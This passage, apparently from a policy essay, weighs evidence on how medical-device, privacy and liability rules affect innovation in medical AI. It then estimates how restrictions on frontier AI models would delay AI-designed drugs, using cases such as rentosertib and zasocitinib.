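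Authorizations averaged 4.8 a month before 2021 and 17.6 a month afterwards. After the action plan, the monthly count grew by 0.148 more devices each month than it had before, a difference of almost two authorizations a month after a year. The 2024 guidance coincided with an immediate increase of 6.1 authorizations a month. The share of newly authorized devices with a change control plan rose from 5.3% in 2024 to 20.4% in 2025.

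Shin concludes that clear rules appear to encourage innovation. That may be true, but the study is weak evidence for it. Shin reports no comparison group, and image-reading AI was improving quickly in these years regardless of what the FDA did. The 2021 action plan mostly described what the agency intended to do. Companies had probably applied for many of the devices authorized in early 2025 before the guidance came out, so the guidance is unlikely to have caused an immediate jump. The figures are still evidence that device rules did not halt American medical AI.

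ArentFox Schiff, an American law firm, argues in *Beyond the Algorithm* that rules covering a device's whole life raise barriers to entry and concentrate the market. Shin found that the share of authorizations going to first-time manufacturers fell from 62.9% before 2021 to 32.3% in 2025. But total authorizations grew so much that the number of newcomers probably rose, from about three a month to more than five.

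### What followed the announcement of the AI Act

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined whether the announcement of the AI Act had held back medical AI in the EU. They compared the periods before and after the announcement, using six years of data on AI device approvals, new patent filings for AI healthcare products and venture capital for AI healthcare companies. The data came from the FDA, the Health AI Register, the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent database and the OECD.

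Graham and Nur Akcan found no sustained, statistically significant change in any source except the OECD's, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries. The OECD publishes figures on venture investment in AI, so this difference is probably in funding. It doesn't show that the AI Act had an effect, since investors had favoured American start-ups long before anyone drafted the Act. On approvals, they conclude that the announcement did not lead to significant changes, contrary to what earlier research had suggested.

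This is useful evidence against claims that the AI Act caused an immediate collapse. It does not measure the cost of complying, since no company had to comply with the high-risk duties during the study. At most, it could detect companies or investors pulling back because they expected the rules.

Any chilling effect would be hard to see in approvals, because companies that won approval a year after the announcement had usually started work on their devices well before the law was announced. If the draft law discouraged companies from starting projects in 2022, approvals might not fall until 2025 or later. Investment should fall sooner, because investors can change their minds in weeks.

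Timing also makes it hard to isolate the AI Act's effect on approvals. The Commission published the draft act on April 21, 2021 (*The EU passes the AI Act*), and the stricter device law began to apply five weeks later, so a fall in approvals after that spring could easily have been due to device law. The excitement about AI that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could also have hidden a fall caused by the AI Act. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove there was no effect, because a modest decline is easy to miss in a few years of uneven data.

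The study will be worth repeating after August 2028. Researchers could then compare AI devices with similar software that the duties don't cover. This would separate the AI Act's effects from those of device law much better than relying on a single date.

### What companies report, and who paid for the research

The best survey of medical software makers is independent of industry but small. In April 2025, Svempe, of Riga Stradiņš University, emailed 691 addresses of companies with software in the EU's medical device database and got 35 replies. She asked about medical device law, not the AI Act, and some of the companies' products don't use AI.

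| What companies reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Significant or severe impact from extra costs | 31 of 35 |
| Significant or severe impact from extra time | 22 of 35 |
| Problems with notified bodies | 20 of the 29 that needed one |
| Cancelled a new product launch | 6 of the 26 that had planned one |
| Discontinued a product | 8 of the 23 that had more than one |
| Leaving, or already out of, the EU market with at least one product still sold elsewhere | 6 of 35 |
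| Considering closing down | 10 of 35 |

Companies with a grievance were probably more likely to respond to the survey. If none of the companies that didn't respond had withdrawn a product from the EU, the six that reported doing so would be less than 1% of the companies the survey reached. The true share is probably between that and the 17% found among respondents. Even the lower figure would mean that some patients lost access to software still available elsewhere, though the survey doesn't show whether that software was good.

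HealthAI's *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* (2026) draws on 20 consultations with companies, public bodies, academics and civil society, and concludes that support to help companies comply is arriving later than the duties. Roche and Philips, which both sell medical technology, paid for the report. COCIR, a trade body for makers of medical imaging and health IT, forecast that the proposed AI Act would bring AI devices to European patients three times later than to Americans and raise compliance costs by 30–40%, but nobody can check this until the duties apply.

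MedTech Europe has also estimated that AI could save about 400,000 lives a year in Europe, a figure repeated in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*. The estimate covers the potential of AI across European healthcare, including tools that are already on sale and tools that nobody has built, so multiplying it by the years of delay would not give the number of lives lost to regulation. That number would include only the lives that the delayed products would have saved.

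A medical AI research project called APPRISE is a better example of harm, because the rules ended it. Its researchers wanted to run a large trial. Device law permits trials of software that doesn't yet have a CE mark, but *Artificial intelligence in healthcare faces regulatory challenges* explains that authorizing this trial required nearly as much paperwork as the finished product would have. The article attributes this to the combination of the software's higher risk class under device law and its high-risk status under the AI Act. Because the AI Act's duties haven't begun, the Act contributed through a chilling effect. Requiring nearly complete documentation before a trial also seems self-defeating, because developers use trials to find out whether a tool is worth finishing.

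OpenEvidence's departure from Europe got far more attention and is harder to interpret. On April 27, 2026, the company blocked users in the EU and the UK, citing "regulatory uncertainty" over the AI Act. ICT&Health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026) reported that the tool was classed as high-risk under the Act and that the company said it could not realistically meet the obligations.

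But the high-risk duties were still months away at the earliest, and the AI Act isn't law in the UK. At first, the page that replaced the service gave users contact details for members of the European Parliament. In *The Need for Regulatory Certainty on Medical AI*, De Angelis, Sacchi and colleagues (2026) describe the shutdown as voluntary and say it appeared to use doctors' frustration as a form of lobbying. They also think regulatory ambiguity is a real obstacle, so they are not simply defending the law. The July postponement gave the company an extra year, until August 2028, before any high-risk duties for medical devices apply. If it still stays away, the deadline was probably not its main reason for leaving.

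AI scribes write up a doctor's notes during a consultation, and many might count as low-risk administrative software. According to ICT&Health, many healthcare providers are still delaying their use to avoid regulatory uncertainty. Clearer guidance could fix this problem without changing the law.

### State limits on AI therapy

Most of the rules above slow medical AI or make it more expensive, but some American states have gone further. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bans AI therapy, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative and other supporting tasks. California regulates how chatbots present themselves when they give health information, and North Carolina has considered requiring a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with such information.

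These rules are also meant to protect patients. Someone in a mental health crisis may take a chatbot's bad advice, and no licensed professional would be responsible for the result. The R Street Institute, which opposes the restrictions, accepts that AI health advice has sometimes led to bad outcomes. It would rather address them through existing law, user education and perhaps requiring users to give special consent. It also argues that an AI system that talks to people about their health is engaging in speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than medical conduct such as surgery. However, human therapists also deliver treatment by talking, and states have long licensed them.

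Illinois's ban gives companies no way to qualify an AI therapist for use, so running a better trial wouldn't get even an excellent one to patients sooner. The people most likely to lose out are those who can't afford a human therapist or find one with an open appointment. How much they lose depends on whether such products work, which the ban makes harder to learn in Illinois.

People can still discuss their anxiety with a general-purpose chatbot, which limits both the harm the ban does and the protection it gives. Europe has a similar problem. In Svempe's survey, 16 of 35 companies did not think certification worthwhile when they sold to individual consumers, and she argues that some developers avoid it by selling their products as wellness tools. Strict rules for therapy may push people towards products that make no medical claims and have had less testing. An approval route that demanded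 strong evidence would protect patients better than a ban, if small developers could afford it.

### What else holds medical AI back

A medical AI tool can be permitted for sale and still go unused. The European Commission's *Shaping the Future of AI in EU Healthcare*, a summary of an event, reports that only 43% of healthcare professionals use AI in practice.

Payment is a large part of the problem. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that most devices are unprofitable in the United States unless Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays for them. In Europe, each country makes its own payment decisions. The proposed reform of device law would give highly innovative devices a faster assessment, but Freyer and colleagues point out that it has no link to reimbursement. A company could therefore be certified sooner and still wait just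 as long for health systems to pay. In Svempe's survey, 60% of companies said a government reimbursement scheme would help them, almost as many as wanted help with certification.

Then someone has to connect the tool to the hospital's records, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient won't copy test results into a separate program. In December 2026, OpenEvidence offered to work with any American records system and charge no licence or integration fees, as Pennic reported in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (2026). The company already had a huge number of American users, so the offer suggests that cost and technical work were keeping hospitals from adopting it fully.

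The effect of liability is harder to measure. If a doctor follows an AI tool's advice and the patient is harmed, the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer may all face a lawsuit. If the doctor overrules the tool and is wrong, the tool's output becomes evidence against the doctor. A cautious hospital might avoid both problems by not buying the tool, even if the tool would reduce errors overall.

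Many hospitals also have little proof that the tools help patients. A 510(k) clearance depends on similarity to an existing device, and the company often doesn't have to show that patients live longer or recover faster. A tool can find more abnormalities on scans without improving anyone's health, if the extra ones are harmless or doctors would have found them in time anyway. So hospitals and insurers have good reason to hesitate before paying for such tools.

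Weaker evidence rules might therefore speed products to market without getting them to patients much sooner. In Svempe's survey, 22 of 35 companies said clinical evidence requirements had a significant or severe impact on them. Yet between 21 and 24 of the 35 thought a CE mark was valuable when selling to doctors, institutions, governments or insurers. If regulators stopped requiring this evidence, many of those buyers would probably ask for it themselves.

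## Privacy law, product liability and device approval: measured effects on innovation

Much of the evidence on Europe's medical AI rules comes from surveys and forecasts. Privacy law, product liability and American device approval have a longer record, so economists can compare what companies did before and after the rules changed. These studies are the strongest evidence that rules can discourage innovation, although none of the rules they examine was aimed at preventing catastrophes.

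The research covers both the burden of a rule and uncertainty about it. The burden is what a company spends to comply when it knows exactly what the rule requires. Uncertainty is not knowing whether the rule applies, what would satisfy it, or whether it will soon change. A government usually has to loosen a rule to reduce its burden, but it can often reduce uncertainty just by explaining the rule better. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed the research and found mixed evidence on regulation itself, but consistent evidence that uncertainty discourages investment.

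### Europe's privacy law and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and requires companies to protect that data, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined the law's effect on the app market, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

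The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of the market, so users probably lost little when they went. The drop in new apps was potentially more serious, because total use of newly launched apps, relative to the size of the market, fell by 45%, almost as much as their number. Developers apparently couldn't tell in advance which apps would be popular, so when they launched half as many, they produced roughly half as many successes. If they had been able to predict success, they would have abandoned only the weakest ideas, and few people would have noticed. Janßen and her co-authors estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

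The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group unaffected by the law. The GDPR covers any developer who handles Europeans' data, even one based outside Europe. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six other countries, including India and Japan. Either the law affected apps worldwide or something else caused them to disappear.

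Janßen's team noticed that the apps that disappeared from Google's store when the GDPR arrived had received few updates, and inferred that their developers didn't want to pay for compliance. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed a different cause. In December 2017, Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, the first purge on that scale in the store's ten-year history, which would produce the same pattern. The total number of apps in Apple's store barely changed when the GDPR arrived.

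Google's purge is a poorer explanation for the fall in new apps, since launches also halved in Apple's store. Launches began falling in both stores before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated it or because the app market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR probably prevented some new apps, but the evidence is too weak to say that it halved launches.

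When the survey asked developers about the challenges of compliance, 85% mentioned administrative burdens and 36% mentioned a lack of knowledge about the regulation's details. One developer had removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that studies of company finances have also linked the GDPR to lower revenue and less venture funding. One study of 61 countries found that companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. A fall in venture funding can be an early sign of a chilling effect, but it doesn't show whether the unfunded companies would have made anything useful. The GDPR also created demand for privacy technology, and researchers still disagree about its overall effect on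 innovation.

### A supplier withdraws from medical implants

In the 1980s DuPont sold polymers to makers of medical implants, though this was a tiny part of its business. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the material and, unlike Vitek, could afford to pay damages. Lawsuits rose from 17 in 1989 to 135 a year by 1994. In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told implant makers that it was changing its supply policy because of "unpredictable and excessive costs". Other suppliers also withdrew.

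Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined whether lawsuits over jaw and breast implants had discouraged the invention of other implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints. They used 46,645 American medical device patents with applications from 1985 to 1995, excluding patents on jaw and breast implants. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in implant patents with the change in patents on other medical devices, which served as the similar but unaffected group. After 1990, implant patents fell 36% below the level they would have reached if they had kept pace with patents on other devices.

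Several further checks support this result. Applications to the FDA to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by an estimated 50%. American companies cut their implant patenting more than foreign ones, which could more easily use other suppliers. The six largest patent holders were less affected than other companies, perhaps because they could offer suppliers insurance or find materials abroad. The version Galasso and Luo published in 2022 confirms that patenting of the polymers themselves didn't fall significantly, so most of the lost innovation was among implant makers, even though the lawsuits targeted the suppliers.

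In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of materials for medical implants from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant and the material wasn't defective. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. This recovery after the legal risk went away is better evidence of a chilling effect than most studies offer.

Patenting began to fall in 1990, more than two years before DuPont's letter, so the loss of its materials can't explain the whole decline. Inventors may have expected suppliers to leave, or the scandal may have discouraged them from working on implants. Patent counts also don't measure how many patients went without a useful device. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they call the calculation illustrative, and it doesn't fully account for the injuries that greater caution may have prevented.

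Liability doesn't usually have this effect. Two earlier large studies found that, on average, companies facing more liability did more research or took out more patents, partly because they invented safer products. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits reduced new products in the affected device categories, but didn't reduce patenting and seemed to encourage safer devices. The implant case was different because the threat fell on a supplier that had little to gain from implants and didn't control their design.

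### The first maker waits longest

Uncertainty can also slow a company that is willing to meet every requirement. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek FDA approval for a new type of high-risk device with the companies that followed it. The first company's approval took 34% longer, an extra 7.2 months. Stern estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found regulatory advantages for the first company.

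*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of obstacles facing medical software, explains that Stern separates the time regulators need to understand an unfamiliar technology from a second problem, a company's uncertainty about what its application should contain. A longer wait may be worthwhile if the FDA is learning how a device behaves inside the body, but it is much harder to defend if the company is guessing which tests to run.

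According to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, approval delays fell when regulators published objective guidance. Later companies benefit from the first applicant's work, because by then the FDA has decided what evidence it wants. This gives companies a reason to let a rival apply first, which is bad for patients if everyone waits.

Stern's comparison of approval times can't show how many companies gave up before applying. Guidance also may not have caused all of the improvement in approval times, since the FDA is more likely to publish guidance once it understands a technology well.

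### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence and premarket approval, which costs a company $75 million on average. Class II devices usually need only a 510(k) clearance, which costs $24 million on average. Most Class I devices only require the company to register its facility. (The cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies.)

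The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class, with less strict rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used these changes to test how much the stricter rules had held back innovation. Rogers linked FDA records to patents, insurance claims and injury reports, and compared each reclassified device with three groups: devices that had looked similar beforehand, devices for related conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later.

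| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Device types reclassified | 12 | 56 |
| New patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Entry by new companies | 600% more in FDA applications | 72% more in patents |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious harm to patients | No clear change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down by 61–71% |

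The increase in new companies started from a low base of about one newcomer per device type every ten years, so it is less dramatic than it looks. But after a move from Class III to Class II, companies with the least FDA experience, which fixed costs should hurt most, submitted about 850% more devices, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced.

Injuries surprisingly fell after the second kind of move. Rogers's explanation is that companies lost a legal defence along with the regulation. In the 1990s, a company with FDA clearance could often use it to defeat a lawsuit. A company making Class I devices had no such protection, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved most among large companies, which couldn't escape damages by going bankrupt, and it didn't improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015 whose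 makers had already lost the defence.

These results don't justify relaxing every device rule. The FDA chose devices that it already considered relatively safe, and only 12 moved out of the strictest class. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II no longer worsens safety once that type has been around for about 30 years, and that the same is true of a move to Class I after about 63 years. For newer products, testing can be worth the delay. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, which compares American and European device rules, concludes that the American level of testing is close to the best available trade-off and that Europe could benefit from more testing.

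### A month without ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was a rare test of what happens when a government suddenly takes away a general-purpose AI tool. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban at the end of March over privacy concerns and lifted it about four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing Italian users of the code-sharing site GitHub with Austrian and French ones, using a sample of more than 8,000 professional users. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing software on a given day halved in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear change. Italians also used Tor more and searched more for virtual private networks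 (VPNs), both of which can get around internet blocks. The researchers suspected that programmers had lost time looking for ways around the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), so the 50% figure is out of date. The new paper covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. The ban had no systematic effect on the total output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. They may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes before the ban.

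The study covers only four working days after the ban. ChatGPT in 2023 was also far weaker than current models, so a ban today could do more damage. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an assistant designed for writing code, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one AI tool among several, and it suggests that people adapt within days when they have good substitutes.

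Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies whose work was more and less exposed to the technology, and found that the more exposed companies underperformed by around 9% during the ban. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), an article from the business school where Bertomeu's team did part of the research, suggested that the ban might be "the strongest evidence to date of the technology's transformative impact".

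A month of lost work can't explain a fall that large. A company worth 15 times its annual profit earns about half a percent of its value each month, so even a company that made no profit during the ban should have lost less than 1%. Investors may have feared that the ban would last for years or that Italy would restrict other AI tools. If so, most of the fall reflected uncertainty about future rules. Exposed companies may also have had a bad month for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

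### Which effects would reach frontier AI

The fixed costs that discouraged small app developers should matter much less to frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and state laws largely exempt the smaller ones. But small organizations could still face fixed costs indirectly, because a laboratory has to meet security requirements to get vetted access to a biology model.

The implant case is a closer match for AI. A frontier model, like a polymer, is a general-purpose input that a few large companies sell to many industries. If a developer became liable for whatever a biotech start-up did with its model, it could stop serving biotech and lose little revenue. The start-ups would lose a model they can't build themselves. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this could happen. Anthropic's block on professional biology has already had a similar effect, although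 the company was worried about weapons rather than lawsuits.

Congress's liability exemption for suppliers of implant materials would be harder to apply to AI. DuPont knew little about how its customers designed their implants, so there was a good case for holding the implant makers responsible. A frontier developer trains and tests the model and usually knows more about its dangers than any customer. A blanket exemption would therefore protect the company best placed to prevent harm. A narrower exemption might cover developers that had met a published safety standard, so they would also know what was required of them.

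Uncertainty also affects frontier developers, even those with large legal departments. Like the first maker of a new device, the first company whose model reaches a new level of danger won't know what evidence of safety is enough, because nobody has settled it. Published tests would help that company and would probably help later rivals even more. Disputes over whose rules apply add to the uncertainty. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen warn that President Trump's order against state AI laws, which was meant to protect innovation, could disrupt it by making the rules less predictable.

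The current laws in California, New York and the EU don't require approval, so delays in approval would matter only if governments started to require it. Those delays could then do more harm than they do with medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which slow assessment weakens the incentive to develop devices because it uses up part of the patent's life. Frontier models go out of date much faster than patents expire. If models are replaced as quickly as Anthropic has replaced Fable 5, one that spent an extra seven months in review might be obsolete before anyone could use it.

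Rules can also change what companies work on. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that after the GDPR some companies moved from radically new products to incremental improvements. A frontier developer might do the same if each new model required a long review but updates didn't. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, worry that limits on model size could block safer designs. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and control. When a technology's risks are uncertain, they generally prefer liability to advance restrictions, which they would use only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms.

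That preference works less well for catastrophes. The devices that became safer after deregulation had been in use for decades, and their makers could expect to pay for the injuries they caused. Rogers found that safety improved least among small companies, which could limit what they owed by going bankrupt. Frontier models are new, and even the largest AI company could not pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so bankruptcy would limit what it owed too.

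## AI-designed drugs: where the years go

The seven extra months that Stern measured for the first maker of a new kind of device are short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug. OpenAI says a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to American approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. People who argue that AI safety leads to deaths often have new drugs in mind, so it matters which of those years a better model could save.

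So far AI has mostly shortened the early work on a drug, before anyone takes it. Restrictions on frontier models and biological design tools affect that same early work, but most of the wait comes later.

### From target to patient

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. They look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then make and test variants until one seems good enough to be a preclinical candidate. After safety tests in animals, they ask a regulator for permission to try the drug in people.

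The trial figures below are the FDA's, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The discovery figure comes from Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI.

| Stage | What it tests | People | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, up to a preclinical candidate | Whether a molecule is worth developing | None | 2.5 to 4 years | – |
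| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug seems to work | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 | Whether it beats the alternative, and is safe in more people | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
| FDA review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | None | About 6 months for priority reviews, 10 for others | – |

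Multiplying the three pass rates gives a 6–7% chance that a drug entering phase 1 will get through phase 3. OpenAI gives a higher figure of one approval for every ten drugs that enter trials. The table understates how long trials take, because companies spend months between phases analyzing results, raising money and setting up the next trial.

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a cost of up to $2.6 billion per drug. Estimates that large include spending on drugs that fail. Late failures cost the most because the company has already paid for a trial with hundreds or thousands of patients. AI could therefore save more money by predicting which drugs will fail than by designing molecules faster.

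### What AI has shortened

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best-documented case of AI speeding up drug discovery. The disease gradually scars and stiffens the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

Insilico's software combined biological data from scarred tissue with research papers and patents to rank proteins as potential drug targets. TNIK, which few drug developers had explored for this disease, ranked first in one category. A second program then generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones.

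This took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico's estimate of the usual time implies that AI saved one to two and a half years. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives a longer industry norm of three to five years, which would make the saving larger. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18 months, and a reported cost of only $150,000, are the industry's own figures. Nobody ran the same project without AI for comparison.

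General-purpose models now speed up other early steps, such as designing binders, small proteins that attach to a target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models had a day or two to do work that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. Outside laboratories confirmed binders for 14 of the 15 targets.

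Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes an early trial in which a Stanford system built on Claude took 20 minutes to search for gene variants linked to a disease. Such a search can take months, mostly because the data is messy.

These gains are large, but they affect small parts of the process. Laboratory tests of the binders still take weeks, and Anthropic says finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug-like molecule.

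### Rentosertib in patients

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) describes the first test of rentosertib in people with IPF. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. The researchers mainly checked safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath.

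Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 in the 17 on placebo. Both averages are imprecise because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 10.9 to 185.9 on the drug and from –116.1 to 75.6 on placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges puts the difference at 119 millilitres, plus or minus about 125, so chance could explain it.

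Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The result justified a bigger trial, but it's too early to say that AI has found a treatment for lung fibrosis.

Insilico skipped phase 2b, the larger mid-stage trial that often comes next, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. This saves time but raises the risk of an expensive failure. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in phase 3. The trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks. Its main measure is how fast lung capacity declines, according to Respiratory Therapy.

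### No approvals yet

By December 2026, no regulator had approved a drug discovered or designed by AI. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has come closest. It has passed phase 3 trials, but people disagree about whether it counts as an AI-designed drug.

The biotech company Nimbus found zasocitinib by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulations and machine learning. Other companies already knew about the drug's target, a protein called TYK2. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. The Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought the compound for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*.

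Takeda's two main phase 3 trials of zasocitinib enrolled 693 and 1,108 people. After 16 weeks, about 70% of those taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. A third trial, with 606 people, compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

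| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped assess compounds against a known target | Passed phase 3; under review in the US and Europe |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimized an antibody | Two phase 3 trials; results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3; results due around October 2029 |
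| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed in an early trial |

AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau warns that the advantage might not last. Insilico's own researchers noted that these drugs have generally failed about as often as others in phase 2. A likely reason is that phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Even an excellent AI-designed molecule can fail in phase 2 if it acts on the wrong target.

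These results come from an earlier generation of tools. Nimbus identified zasocitinib two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Insilico designed rentosertib with its own specialized software. Blocking biologists from using a frontier model wouldn't have delayed either drug. The trial results are also weak evidence of how well drugs designed with 2026 models will do.

### Thirteen weeks without the best model

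Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four years for discovery, seven for trials and one for review. If a restriction takes away a lab's best AI model for 13 weeks during discovery, and the lab works at 80% speed with a substitute, it falls behind by a fifth of that time, or 2.6 weeks.

If a regulator instead puts a trial on hold for six months, and the company can do nothing useful in the meantime, the drug arrives six months late, which is ten times the first delay.

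| Interruption | Delay to the drug |
|---|---|
| 13 weeks without the best model, working at 80% speed | 2.6 weeks |
| 13 weeks, working at half speed | 6.5 weeks |
| 13 weeks, working at a tenth of the speed | 11.7 weeks |
| One year, working at 80% speed | 10.4 weeks |
| Six-month hold on a trial | 26 weeks |

The 80% figure is plausible for some work. Anthropic had two models design binders for many targets at once. Of the designs from Opus 4.8, the weaker model, 22.6% bound, compared with 26.7% of those from Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.8 produced about 85% as many working designs per attempt. The gap between Opus 4.8 and the later Mythos 5 may be wider, since Anthropic said Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design tenfold. A lab that lost a tenfold speed-up on all its work would be in the third row, though few labs could use a model for everything they do.

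By the same arithmetic, if AI found the right molecule overnight but sped up nothing else, developing a drug would still take eight years instead of 12.

### When the loss is a discovery

The calculation assumes that the lab ends up with the same drug, only later. A better model might also find a better drug, and then a short interruption could do much more harm.

Suppose a field sends 25 candidates into trials every 13 weeks. Ten percent of those designed with the best model eventually win approval, compared with 8% of those designed with the substitute. Thirteen weeks without the best model then reduces approvals from 2.5 to 2 on average. If finding a replacement for the missing half a drug takes five years, the loss to patients is equivalent to one drug arriving 130 weeks late. Delaying all 2.5 drugs by 2.6 weeks would add up to only 6.5 weeks of delay. In this example, the loss from the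 lower approval rate is 20 times the loss from the delay.

This is a serious objection to measuring the effect of restrictions only in weeks. It is stronger when trials are scarce, because choosing the right candidates matters more when a company can test only a few. But it depends on better models producing drugs that succeed more often, and phase 2 results so far show no such improvement. If candidates designed with recent frontier models start passing phase 2 at 50% instead of 33%, losing access to those models will look much more harmful.

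Producing more candidates doesn't help in the same way. Insilico has nominated 31 preclinical candidates, received permission to test 13 of them in people, and taken one into phase 3. Some of the other 18 are probably too new to be ready, and others may have been unpromising. Still, the company seems to find candidates faster than it can test them.

When a disease has no treatment and no promising molecule, delays in discovery make patients wait longer. OpenAI says 300 million people worldwide with rare diseases are waiting for better treatments. For patients with no promising molecule, a model that found the first plausible target would be worth far more than one that shortened a project already under way.

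### What sets the pace of a trial

Recruiting patients often takes longer than treating them. In the rentosertib trial, each patient takes the drug or placebo for a year, but the main results will come about three years after the trial's first dose. Finding 320 suitable people at 47 centers and finishing the analysis will take up most of the other two years.

Generate Biomedicines plans to enroll 786 people in each of two asthma trials of its drug GB-0895. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company doesn't expect to finish enrolling until the first half of 2028.

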